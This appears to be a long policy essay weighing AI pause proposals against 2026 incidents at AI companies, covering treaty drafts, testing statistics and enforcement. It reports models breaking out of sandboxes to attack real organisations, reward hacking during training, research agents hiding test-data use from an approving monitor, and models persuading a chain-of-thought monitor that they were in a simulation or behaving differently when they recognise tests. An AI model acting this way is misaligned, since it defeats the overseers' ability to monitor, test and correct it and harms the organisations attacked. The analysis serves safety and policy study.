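An incident at the UK AI Security Institute is harder to blame on a careless set-up. On 4 August the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which testers had deliberately given it access. The model again ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. But many useful agents have to work on the internet, and a company that can't seal an agent off depends much more on the model's own behaviour.

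On the first question, the adoption gap is again the best explanation, because a sealed sandbox would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. The knowledge gap better explains the models' behaviour. Anthropic gave these models its usual alignment training and tests before they attacked real organisations, and it still cannot fully explain why that was not enough.

### Checks that could not keep up

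Other lapses at Anthropic can be explained without any unsolved scientific problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. This was almost entirely a failure to apply an existing precaution, and an inspector with a checklist could have found it in the first month.

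Anthropic disclosed the lapse in an August risk report, where it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

The flaws in Anthropic's training are a harder case. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was creating reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as tasks a model could cheat on. It removed the flagged environments until they were fixed. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

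In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model was inclined to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. It was also willing to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models behaved as badly.

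So Anthropic knows one cause of misalignment and how to reduce it, but was moving too fast to do so thoroughly. A slowdown would help with this part of the problem even if researchers discovered nothing new, because it would make it easier to apply precautions they already know. Requiring every environment to be checked before anyone trains on it would have much the same effect, and would stop only the work that had got ahead of the checks. Anthropic does not claim that addressing this cause would solve alignment, because it thinks cheating in training is only one cause of the incidents and that future incidents may have others.

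### The training pauses of August 2026

After these incidents, both companies paused some of their work, which many activists had expected them to refuse to do. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Nolan (2026) reports that this pause lasted two weeks and that Anthropic then became the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause. Anthropic had stopped using its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks and had suspended hacking tests of those models by outside partners.

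OpenAI went further with the family of models responsible for most of the attack. It stopped training and running them, and locked away their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August while the company looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller experiments. It described the cost and delay as significant.

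Both companies paused without waiting for their rivals, so competition does not rule out a brief halt. Anthropic paused even though in February it had withdrawn its general pledge to do so. It had also taken some expensive precautions before the incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on one model because of signs of reward hacking, and in the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

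But these pauses are weak evidence that a company would accept the kind PauseAI wants. A company that stops for two weeks can expect to lose little ground to its rivals. The pauses covered only part of each company's work and came after models had attacked real organisations. Each company also decided for itself when to resume. A cynic could see a short pause as an easy way to avoid regulation, although the companies also had an interest in preventing more attacks.

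The reasons for the pauses are better evidence of what is missing than their length. OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with its largest run. A company that knew how to make the next model reliable would have had less need to stop. The pauses therefore weaken the case for an adoption gap and strengthen the case for a knowledge gap. Anyone who cites them as proof that the companies can be trusted should also accept that they suggest alignment is unsolved.

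When work resumed, the most visible changes were to containment and monitoring. Anthropic restarted most of its reinforcement learning with a new classifier to block escape attempts (a classifier is a program that sorts behaviour into allowed and forbidden). OpenAI began resuming some work under tighter controls and expanded its training against the faults it had found. These changes are sensible, but neither company claimed to have solved the underlying problem.

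### A cheap fix for ten known failures

The best evidence that researchers can close some of the knowledge gap comes from a study in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common failures to correct, one at a time. These included deception, flattery, power seeking, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules).

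Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeated the same steps:

1. Read the earlier literature and the results so far, and propose a training method.
2. Submit the code to an AI monitor, which rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. Train a small model for about 30 minutes.
4. Have a separate program score it on three to five safety tests whose questions the agents have never seen.

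The score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model answers honestly 60% of the time and training raises this to 94%, training has closed 0.34 ÷ 0.40 = 85% of the gap to full honesty, but the model still lies 6% of the time. The study combines the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 90%, 80% and 0% of three gaps would score zero, instead of the ordinary average of 57%. This makes it hard to score well by improving on only some of the tests.

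The agents succeeded on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to a summary by Anthropic. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on three standard tests of general ability. The best methods also worked on a safety test hidden from the agents, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed an average of 20%. This comparison favors the agents because it sets their best methods against an average of the human proposals. Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The agents could also learn from over 150 attempts, while each human had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results.

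The agents' low cost may matter more than the contest. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost up to $960, not counting the computers used for training. The study's human researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours.

Most of the models were tiny by current standards, but one experiment used a much larger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, tried to correct it. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use today's AI to align its successors, though it concerns only the ten failures in the study.

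Chen and colleagues also posted the work under a broader title, claiming that automated researchers "Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures". The narrower title, which includes "Well-characterized", is more accurate because the agents could improve a score only after somebody had identified the failure and built tests for it. The study did not cover harder problems, such as how people can supervise an AI whose work they cannot judge.

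Anthropic's incidents over the summer illustrate the difference. Before then, its researchers had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. After the incidents, they could write such a test and train against the failure.

The study also did not check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. That is a serious limitation, because OpenAI's models became more inclined to cheat during reinforcement learning. Agents also tried to cheat in the study itself, in 39 of the 1,601 records of their work (2.4%). Some, for example, used test data and hid this from the monitor that had to approve their code. The researchers excluded the cases they found, but another copy of Opus 4.8 did the checking, and the company warns that future models may not reveal such attempts in their reasoning.

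These results count against PauseAI's advice that empirical alignment researchers should quit, because they show that such work can still produce cheap and useful methods. They count less against its case for a pause. They don't undermine StopAI's premise, because a better score on ten tests doesn't prove that an AGI would stay safe forever. Companies may also fail to adopt the study's method, though they would have little excuse for releasing a model without trying to correct a known failure when the fix costs about a thousand dollars.

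### Whether enforcement would have been enough

The table applies the two readings to each case.

| Case | Knowledge-gap reading | Adoption-gap reading | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Training rewarded cheating, and OpenAI found out only afterwards | OpenAI did not run its monitors and let a suspicious test continue | Adoption gap for the breach, knowledge gap for the agents' behaviour |
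| Anthropic's four incidents | Models explained away signs that their targets were real, for reasons not fully understood | Nobody made sure that the sandbox was sealed | Adoption gap for the break-ins, knowledge gap for the models' behaviour |
| Contractor chats without filters | Little to explain | The filters existed but did not run for 11 months | Adoption gap |
| Flawed training environments | Cheating is only one cause of misalignment | Anthropic added environments faster than it could check them | Adoption gap |
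| Training pauses | The companies needed more evidence that their models were aligned | They stopped late, briefly and only in part | Knowledge gap |
| Automated researchers | Nobody can test for a failure that nobody has thought of | Cheap corrections for known failures are ready to use | A smaller knowledge gap for known failures |

Known precautions would probably have prevented every harm in the table. On this evidence alone, a government should require monitoring, sealed sandboxes and outside inspections, and let development continue. Activists who want a halt have to argue that these precautions will stop working as models improve.

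Some evidence suggests that they might. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads chains of thought after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's persuasive claim to be in a simulation. OpenAI's monitors did well on the Hugging Face records, where the agents were mostly open about what they were doing. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It tries hard to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

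OpenAI's answer is to use several independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. If three controls each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. But if 700 agents each make one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50%. And the controls may not fail independently. If two are AI monitors that read the same chain of thought, an argument that misleads one may well mislead the other.

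However, Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. The filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have stopped all three incidents the company has studied in depth. Its newer models are also more capable but less reckless than their predecessors, so greater ability does not always bring worse behaviour. These results make it reasonable to expect more progress, but they do not show how a model far more capable than current ones would behave.

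The companies now make part of this argument themselves. Anthropic calls the alignment of its models "unsettled science" and gives this as one reason to slow the whole field through coordination. It wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for doing so as soon as possible. Some of its senior leaders have signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing, which the "Pacing the Frontier" petition also demands.

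Anthropic largely agrees with PauseAI about the problem but favors a different remedy. It wants safety research to advance faster than capabilities, which could mean slower training, and it keeps developing models in the meantime. PauseAI wants a halt. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in Planned Obsolescence, personally called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has a good reason to prefer a halt, because a slower pace helps only if people also survive the next failure.

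Precautions would also be hard to enforce on open-source models, even if OpenAI and Anthropic behaved better. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its attacking agents soon. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-source model without a monitor, at home or in a rented data centre, so inspectors would have to find every copy to enforce monitoring. Stopping a few companies from training the model would be much easier. For models that developers intend to give away, a limit on training may be the only precaution that a government can still enforce.

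## When a pause would end, and whether it would close the gaps

A government that limits training also has to decide when to relax the limit. StopAI would never relax it, and PauseAI would wait until somebody can guarantee that a new system is safe. Stop the AI Race sets a condition for starting the coordinated pause it demands, but none for ending it. Other campaigners and researchers have proposed conditions for ending a pause, some of them much easier to meet.

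### Four conditions compared

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people have signed it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing media figure Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

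Stuart Russell, who also signed, denied that this was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, because companies could keep training models that fall short of superintelligence. But that allowance makes the prohibition hard to apply, because nobody can tell before training exactly how capable a model will be. A company could keep building stronger models in good faith until one turned out to be superintelligent.

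Requiring public support gives a say to people who would object even to safe AI. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current, unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since some of the 95% may want some rules without wanting the race to stop, and others may have no opinion. It is also unclear how large a majority would count as "strong" support.

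*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established alignment research group in California. It prohibits the steps towards superintelligence, so nobody has to recognise the last step in advance. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would have blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times the permitted compute. It also restricts research that would make general AI more capable.

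Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions but leave the details open. Researchers might need a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders could add other conditions, for instance about unemployment or the concentration of power.

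All this could take decades. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a long halt, which they could shorten if the problem turned out to be easy. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Their draft puts an Executive Council in charge. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any change of policy. Either country could therefore keep the restrictions in place even if the other wanted to relax them.

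Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would by default let developers train models above a compute threshold while government AI safety institutes tested the models at intervals. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make sure that development of that model paused. The treaty outline has no separate condition for ending the pause.

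| Proposal | What stops | What would let work go ahead | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's proposal | Training above roughly GPT-4's level | A guarantee of safety, with democratic control | Training stays banned |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public support | The prohibition stays |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Training above 10^24 FLOP and some research | Probably a record of success, a consensus on methods and controls on misuse | The halt continues |
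| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Any model that institutes find too risky | No finding of unacceptable risk | Work probably continues |

### Who has to prove what

The evidence will probably be inconclusive in most cases, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will often lose. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A test that reveals a dangerous ability also does not always show that anyone could do harm with it.

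The conditional treaty is unclear about who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that development should pause if the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. But they also write that the institutes "should be convinced" that it does not, which shifts the burden to the developer. These two standards conflict when an institute can establish neither danger nor safety. The institute could ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level, but it would still have to decide what to do if the argument was merely plausible.

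The researchers whose work they review disagree about this too. Luca Righetti assumes that regulators will have to show that a model is dangerous. He points out that a model that can answer questions about biology may still be useless to someone making a weapon. He therefore wants tests that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training can make a biological weapon with an AI's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other dangerous industries do. Ideally a developer would show how its system reaches its conclusions, but they admit that nobody can do this yet.

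Both approaches have a practical weakness. Realistic trials are slow, and Anthropic found that stronger models were already available by the time its longer laboratory studies ended. A regulator that waited for such results before stopping development would always be judging an old model. Requiring affirmative evidence avoids this problem because the developer has to wait for the evidence, but the wait would never end if nobody could produce it.

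In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that governments don't pause most new technologies, so people who want a moratorium must show that its benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks. This is compatible with also placing a burden of proof on developers. With aircraft, somebody first had to persuade legislators that safety rules were needed, and manufacturers then had to show that their aircraft met them.

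### Barnett's warning that the pause would not end

Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that requiring proof of safety would extend a temporary pause by default. An AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so he doubts that any company could prove its system safe within decades, or "perhaps even centuries", without a great advance in understanding how models work internally. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

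Some moratoriums have been short, such as the one on recombinant DNA in 1974. Others have become law. Countries that stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground in 1958 banned such tests by treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning have no end in sight. Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months after the Fukushima accident of 2011, a suspension that became part of a plan to close every plant. A country can also stop a technology's growth without banning it. American companies are allowed to build nuclear plants, but Barnett notes that capacity has barely changed since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding restrictions.

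The recombinant DNA moratorium suggests that whether a pause ends depends partly on the condition set for lifting it. The scientists at Asilomar matched the strictness of containment to the estimated danger, without requiring proof that their experiments were harmless, and work resumed. A pause on AI could end similarly if governments accepted a consensus or a good record as evidence of safety, but not if they insisted on a guarantee.

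One of Barnett's readers argued that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause comes from pauses that do end, and that the push would hardly make an endless one more likely. Another wanted regulators to release particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe, much as a country can ban nuclear explosions and still study nuclear power in laboratories. One reader called for restrictions "forever" on systems that are not "pretty rigorously provably safe". On that view, the rule is like a building code, which nobody expects to expire. Barnett answered that he would accept good permanent rules if people knew how to write them, but that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all.

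Another reader thought that a pause of decades would be worthwhile if it gave a 20% chance of being 80% sure that AI was safe. That may be a good trade-off, but it would not satisfy PauseAI, because accepting it means giving up the demand for proof. Being 80% sure leaves a 20% chance of being wrong, twice the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

How long a pause should last also depends on whose interests count. AI might cure diseases and make people far richer, so a delay of several decades would deprive many people now alive of those benefits. Nick Bostrom calculated that a delay of more than ten million years could be justified if it lowered the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point. Barnett objects that this treats people now living as replaceable and gives full weight to people in the very distant future. Readers who care mainly about their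 own children's lifetimes would accept only a much shorter pause, unless they thought the danger was large and close.

### How many tests a low risk requires

Suppose that governments dropped the demand for proof and would lift the pause for a system with less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure per task. Testers run the system through *n* independent trials, and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that the testers cannot rule out is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

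(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can say the rate is below about 1%. To say it is below one in a million, they need about three million.

A company could run three million one-hour trials in 300 hours, which is less than two weeks, by using 10,000 copies of the system. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests after the incidents of 2026. If none of those runs had led to a break-in, the company could have concluded that the rate of break-ins was below about one in 47,000. At that rate, its models might still have caused about 21 break-ins in the next million runs.

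One in a million may also be far too high for a superintelligence. Suppose it has 1,000 independent chances a day to do something catastrophic. Over a year's 365,000 chances, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^365,000, or about 31%. To bring the yearly risk below one in a million, testers would need to show that the risk per chance was below about 3 × 10^-12, which would take about a trillion trials without a failure.

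Engineers in other industries rarely rely on this kind of evidence. Scholefield and colleagues cite the US nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Showing this from experience alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or about 75 years for 400 reactors. Engineers instead calculate the risk from how often pumps, valves and generators fail and how those failures combine. They can do this because they know what each part is for. Nobody knows what most of the numbers inside a neural network are for, so the knowledge gap is also one reason testing AI is so inefficient.

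The risk on the day the pause ends matters, and so does the risk in the years after. If the yearly risk keeps falling but does so too slowly, failure is still certain in the long run. Each case in the table starts with a yearly risk of 1%.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no failure in 100 years | In 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 95% | 93% | 0% |
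| 1%, then 1/4%, 1/9%, 1/16% and so on | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the middle row, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, though extremely slowly. In the last row, it never exceeds about 1.65%. A regulator cannot determine which row applies by testing a single system, because the answer depends on the systems companies build next. A good condition for lifting a pause would therefore also need rules for later systems, such as a stricter standard for each generation.

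### When a model recognises the test

The rule of 3/*n* works only if the system behaves in tests as it does in real use. Suppose a model does serious harm in one real task out of 100, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 9,999 tests out of 10,000. It would then do harm in only one test in a million. Regulators who ran three million tests would have about a 5% chance of seeing no harm. If they saw none, they would put the risk below one in a million, when the true risk would be 10,000 times higher than that.

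More generally, if a model recognises a share *r* of *n* tests and behaves well whenever it does, the testers can say only that its real failure rate is below 3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *r*)). They would need to know *r*, which a model that hides its intentions could also hide. More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's newer models did harm only after recognising that they were in a simulation, and they might have behaved better if they had believed that real people were at risk. Whether recognition makes a model look better or worse, the test may not show how it would behave in real use.

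A reader of Belrose's essay proposed that testers remove every clue about whether a task was real and sometimes plant false signs that the moment to betray people had come. This would help if the tests were realistic enough. In 2023 the reader thought removing the clues was fairly easy, but later models recognized Anthropic's simulations as fake, which suggests that it is getting harder.

Testing even an honest model on three million versions of the same scenario doesn't amount to three million independent trials. The testers may learn a lot about that scenario without learning anything about one that nobody thought of. Scholefield and colleagues add that small changes to the wording of a test can change the result considerably. If so, passing a test with one wording is weak evidence that the model would pass with another.

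### Whether a pause would help researchers learn

Since tests alone can't justify much confidence, a pause would have to give researchers time to understand AI better. Belrose thinks a pause would hinder that. In her view, researchers align a complex system by watching it misbehave, correcting it and trying again, and a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4.

Belrose points to the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and mostly produced theory and toy experiments. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. Researchers later made progress by training language models on people's ratings of their answers, which made the models both better behaved and more useful. Belrose concludes that alignment research is almost inseparable from capabilities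 research.

The history shows only that theory without capable models achieved little. A pause today would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4, and they could go on studying them for years because PauseAI's limit applies to training. Researchers can also learn from small models. In the study in which AI agents corrected ten known alignment failures, most of the training runs took about half an hour.

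The incidents of 2026 support her more strongly. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered how reckless their models could be only after building very capable ones and giving them difficult tasks. A pause in 2023 would have prevented the attacks, but it would also have prevented researchers from learning about this fault. The same incidents also count against her optimism. She wrote that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, yet its successors attacked real organisations despite years of further alignment work.

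MIRI's draft would give researchers less freedom than PauseAI's proposal. They could train existing models further only up to 10^23 FLOP, and above 10^22 FLOP they could use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP they would need no permission. The largest group of chips the draft leaves unmonitored, equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100s and worth about $500,000, could do 10^22 FLOP of training in about a week at full speed, so small experiments could continue.

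The restrictions on research could do more damage than the limits on computing. If Belrose is right that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, officials would often have to decide whether a new alignment method also made AI more capable, and forbid it if it did. She expects such approvals to slow safety research as drug approvals slow medicine. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but any official would have found it hard to decide whether to allow training on people's ratings.

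PauseAI's published reply is that an agency could approve particular training runs, but this works only for cautious steps just above the limit. Its fallback is to use other technologies to make people more intelligent. That would at least not require a more powerful AI, but it would probably take a generation or more.

Another way to speed up the research is to let AI do it, which could make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues think this might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble. An early AGI might be too weak to solve the hardest problems, while a stronger one would be more dangerous if misaligned. People would also need a good reason to trust its results.

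The conditional treaty avoids much of Belrose's objection. Development would continue until an institute identified a danger, so researchers would have the most capable models available when the pause began. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police everyone who runs it, which is much harder than stopping its training. Pausing late would therefore be better for research if a clear warning came first, but could be disastrous if the first clear sign of danger was a model that people could no longer control.

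### The jump when training resumes

Belrose also fears a hardware overhang, a sudden leap in capability that could follow a pause if chips kept improving during it. Chips are probably a smaller part of the problem than algorithms. By her figures, chips would improve 16-fold in ten years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third every year, which over ten years would be a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. Together, the two would give a factor of about 945,000.

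Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since companies could not sell or fully test the results. But even an improvement of 1.5 times a year would compound to a factor of about 58 in ten years. This compounding is the best argument for restricting research as MIRI's draft does. PauseAI also supports a pause on relevant algorithms, though it admits that software is harder to trace than hardware.

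A sudden jump matters because it disrupts the process of correcting mistakes. When each system is only slightly stronger than the last, people can use older, thoroughly tested systems to help align the new one. After a large jump, the new system might outwit both the people and their older systems. Belrose notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who is far more pessimistic than she is, also sees the main danger as the need to get everything right on the first critical try.

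Governments could soften the jump by raising the limit gradually. If they started at 10^24 FLOP and tripled the limit every year, it would reach 10^26 in just over four years. Belrose doubts they would be so patient. She expects lifting the pause to become a political battle with little connection to the state of safety research, and she thinks countries in the pause would want to lift it at once if those outside were catching up. Barnett thinks governments might instead be so afraid of the jump that they would keep extending the pause, which would make the eventual jump even larger.

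PauseAI answers that nobody should resume training until people know how to build safe AI, including AI trained on more advanced hardware. This is a good answer if the condition requires safety methods that work on the models companies could build after the jump, not just on those available during the pause.

### Why companies and states would obey

If companies and states neglect the precautions they already know of, it is fair to ask why they would obey a pause, when they would lose far more by it. A government that wanted a pause could enforce it against the companies on its own territory, because a halt is easier to check than a safety test. It is much harder to explain why governments would want a pause and keep to it.

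Barnett compares the problem to tax havens. Most governments would be better off if none undercut the others on tax, yet some countries do it because they gain so much. A country that built advanced AI while the rest of the world held back might gain far more. Belrose adds that countries outside a pause would try to attract the companies and researchers that it drove away. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

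MIRI's draft tries to make cheating both difficult and dangerous:

- Intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips, and owners would have to move any group larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored buildings.
- Inspectors would check what the chips were computing, at first by having continuous physical access to them.
- Members would monitor and interview researchers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI.
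- Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.
- Countries could impose sanctions on a violator and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

The unmonitored groups of chips would be too slow to help a cheat much. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. But this protection depends on the ban on research. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, after five years 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as 243 (3^5) times that amount does today. Barnett has estimated that 10^24 FLOP might eventually be enough to train human-level AI if machines learned as efficiently as the human brain, so the draft's limit may offer no margin in the long run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new method that needed few chips could defeat the whole system.

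Of the means of verification, Scholefield and colleagues consider customs records and financial intelligence the most feasible, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally mechanisms built into the chips. The most feasible methods reveal the least. A customs record can show that a country bought 10,000 chips, but not whether they are running an old model or training a new one. Chip-based mechanisms could show this, but they need more research, and owners might have to replace or refit hardware they already use.

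The draft's most serious weakness is political. It allows inspectors into suspicious sites within 24 hours, but the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections on their own territory and any formal finding of their own guilt. Both countries would still have spies and satellites, and the draft forbids them to interfere with each other's. If one found good evidence that the other was cheating, though, its strongest remedy would be to attack a nuclear power. The draft says that members will not treat such an attack as aggression, but no government could count on that.

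Past treaties give limited grounds for hope. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that international treaties have mostly failed to achieve their aims, though those that cover trade or finance, or that include means of enforcement, have done better. One proposal they discuss would therefore have members refuse to trade AI products with countries that don't meet common safety standards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving.

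Four failures of that treaty are tolerable because none of them ended the world. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence might. If ten countries each had a 1% chance per year of secretly building one, the chance that none would succeed in 20 years would be 0.99^200, or about 13%. A treaty that is good by ordinary standards could therefore fail, but a delay of 10 or 15 years would still be valuable if researchers used it well.

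Barnett thinks governments could enforce a very long pause only by watching everyone who might train an AI, and that this would probably require a global police state. One of his readers replied that countries would sooner give up the pause than accept such surveillance. If the reader is right, the pause is less dangerous than Barnett fears but also less likely to last. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers in their draft, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

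Verification can reassure a government that wants a pause but suspects its rivals of cheating, though a government that sees little danger would still need to be persuaded to stop. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to do so. They therefore propose starting with openness and confidence-building between governments, which require little sacrifice, and adding restrictions as political support grows. Countries have usually built up arms control this way, but each year of delay leaves inspectors with more chips to find and better algorithms to contain.
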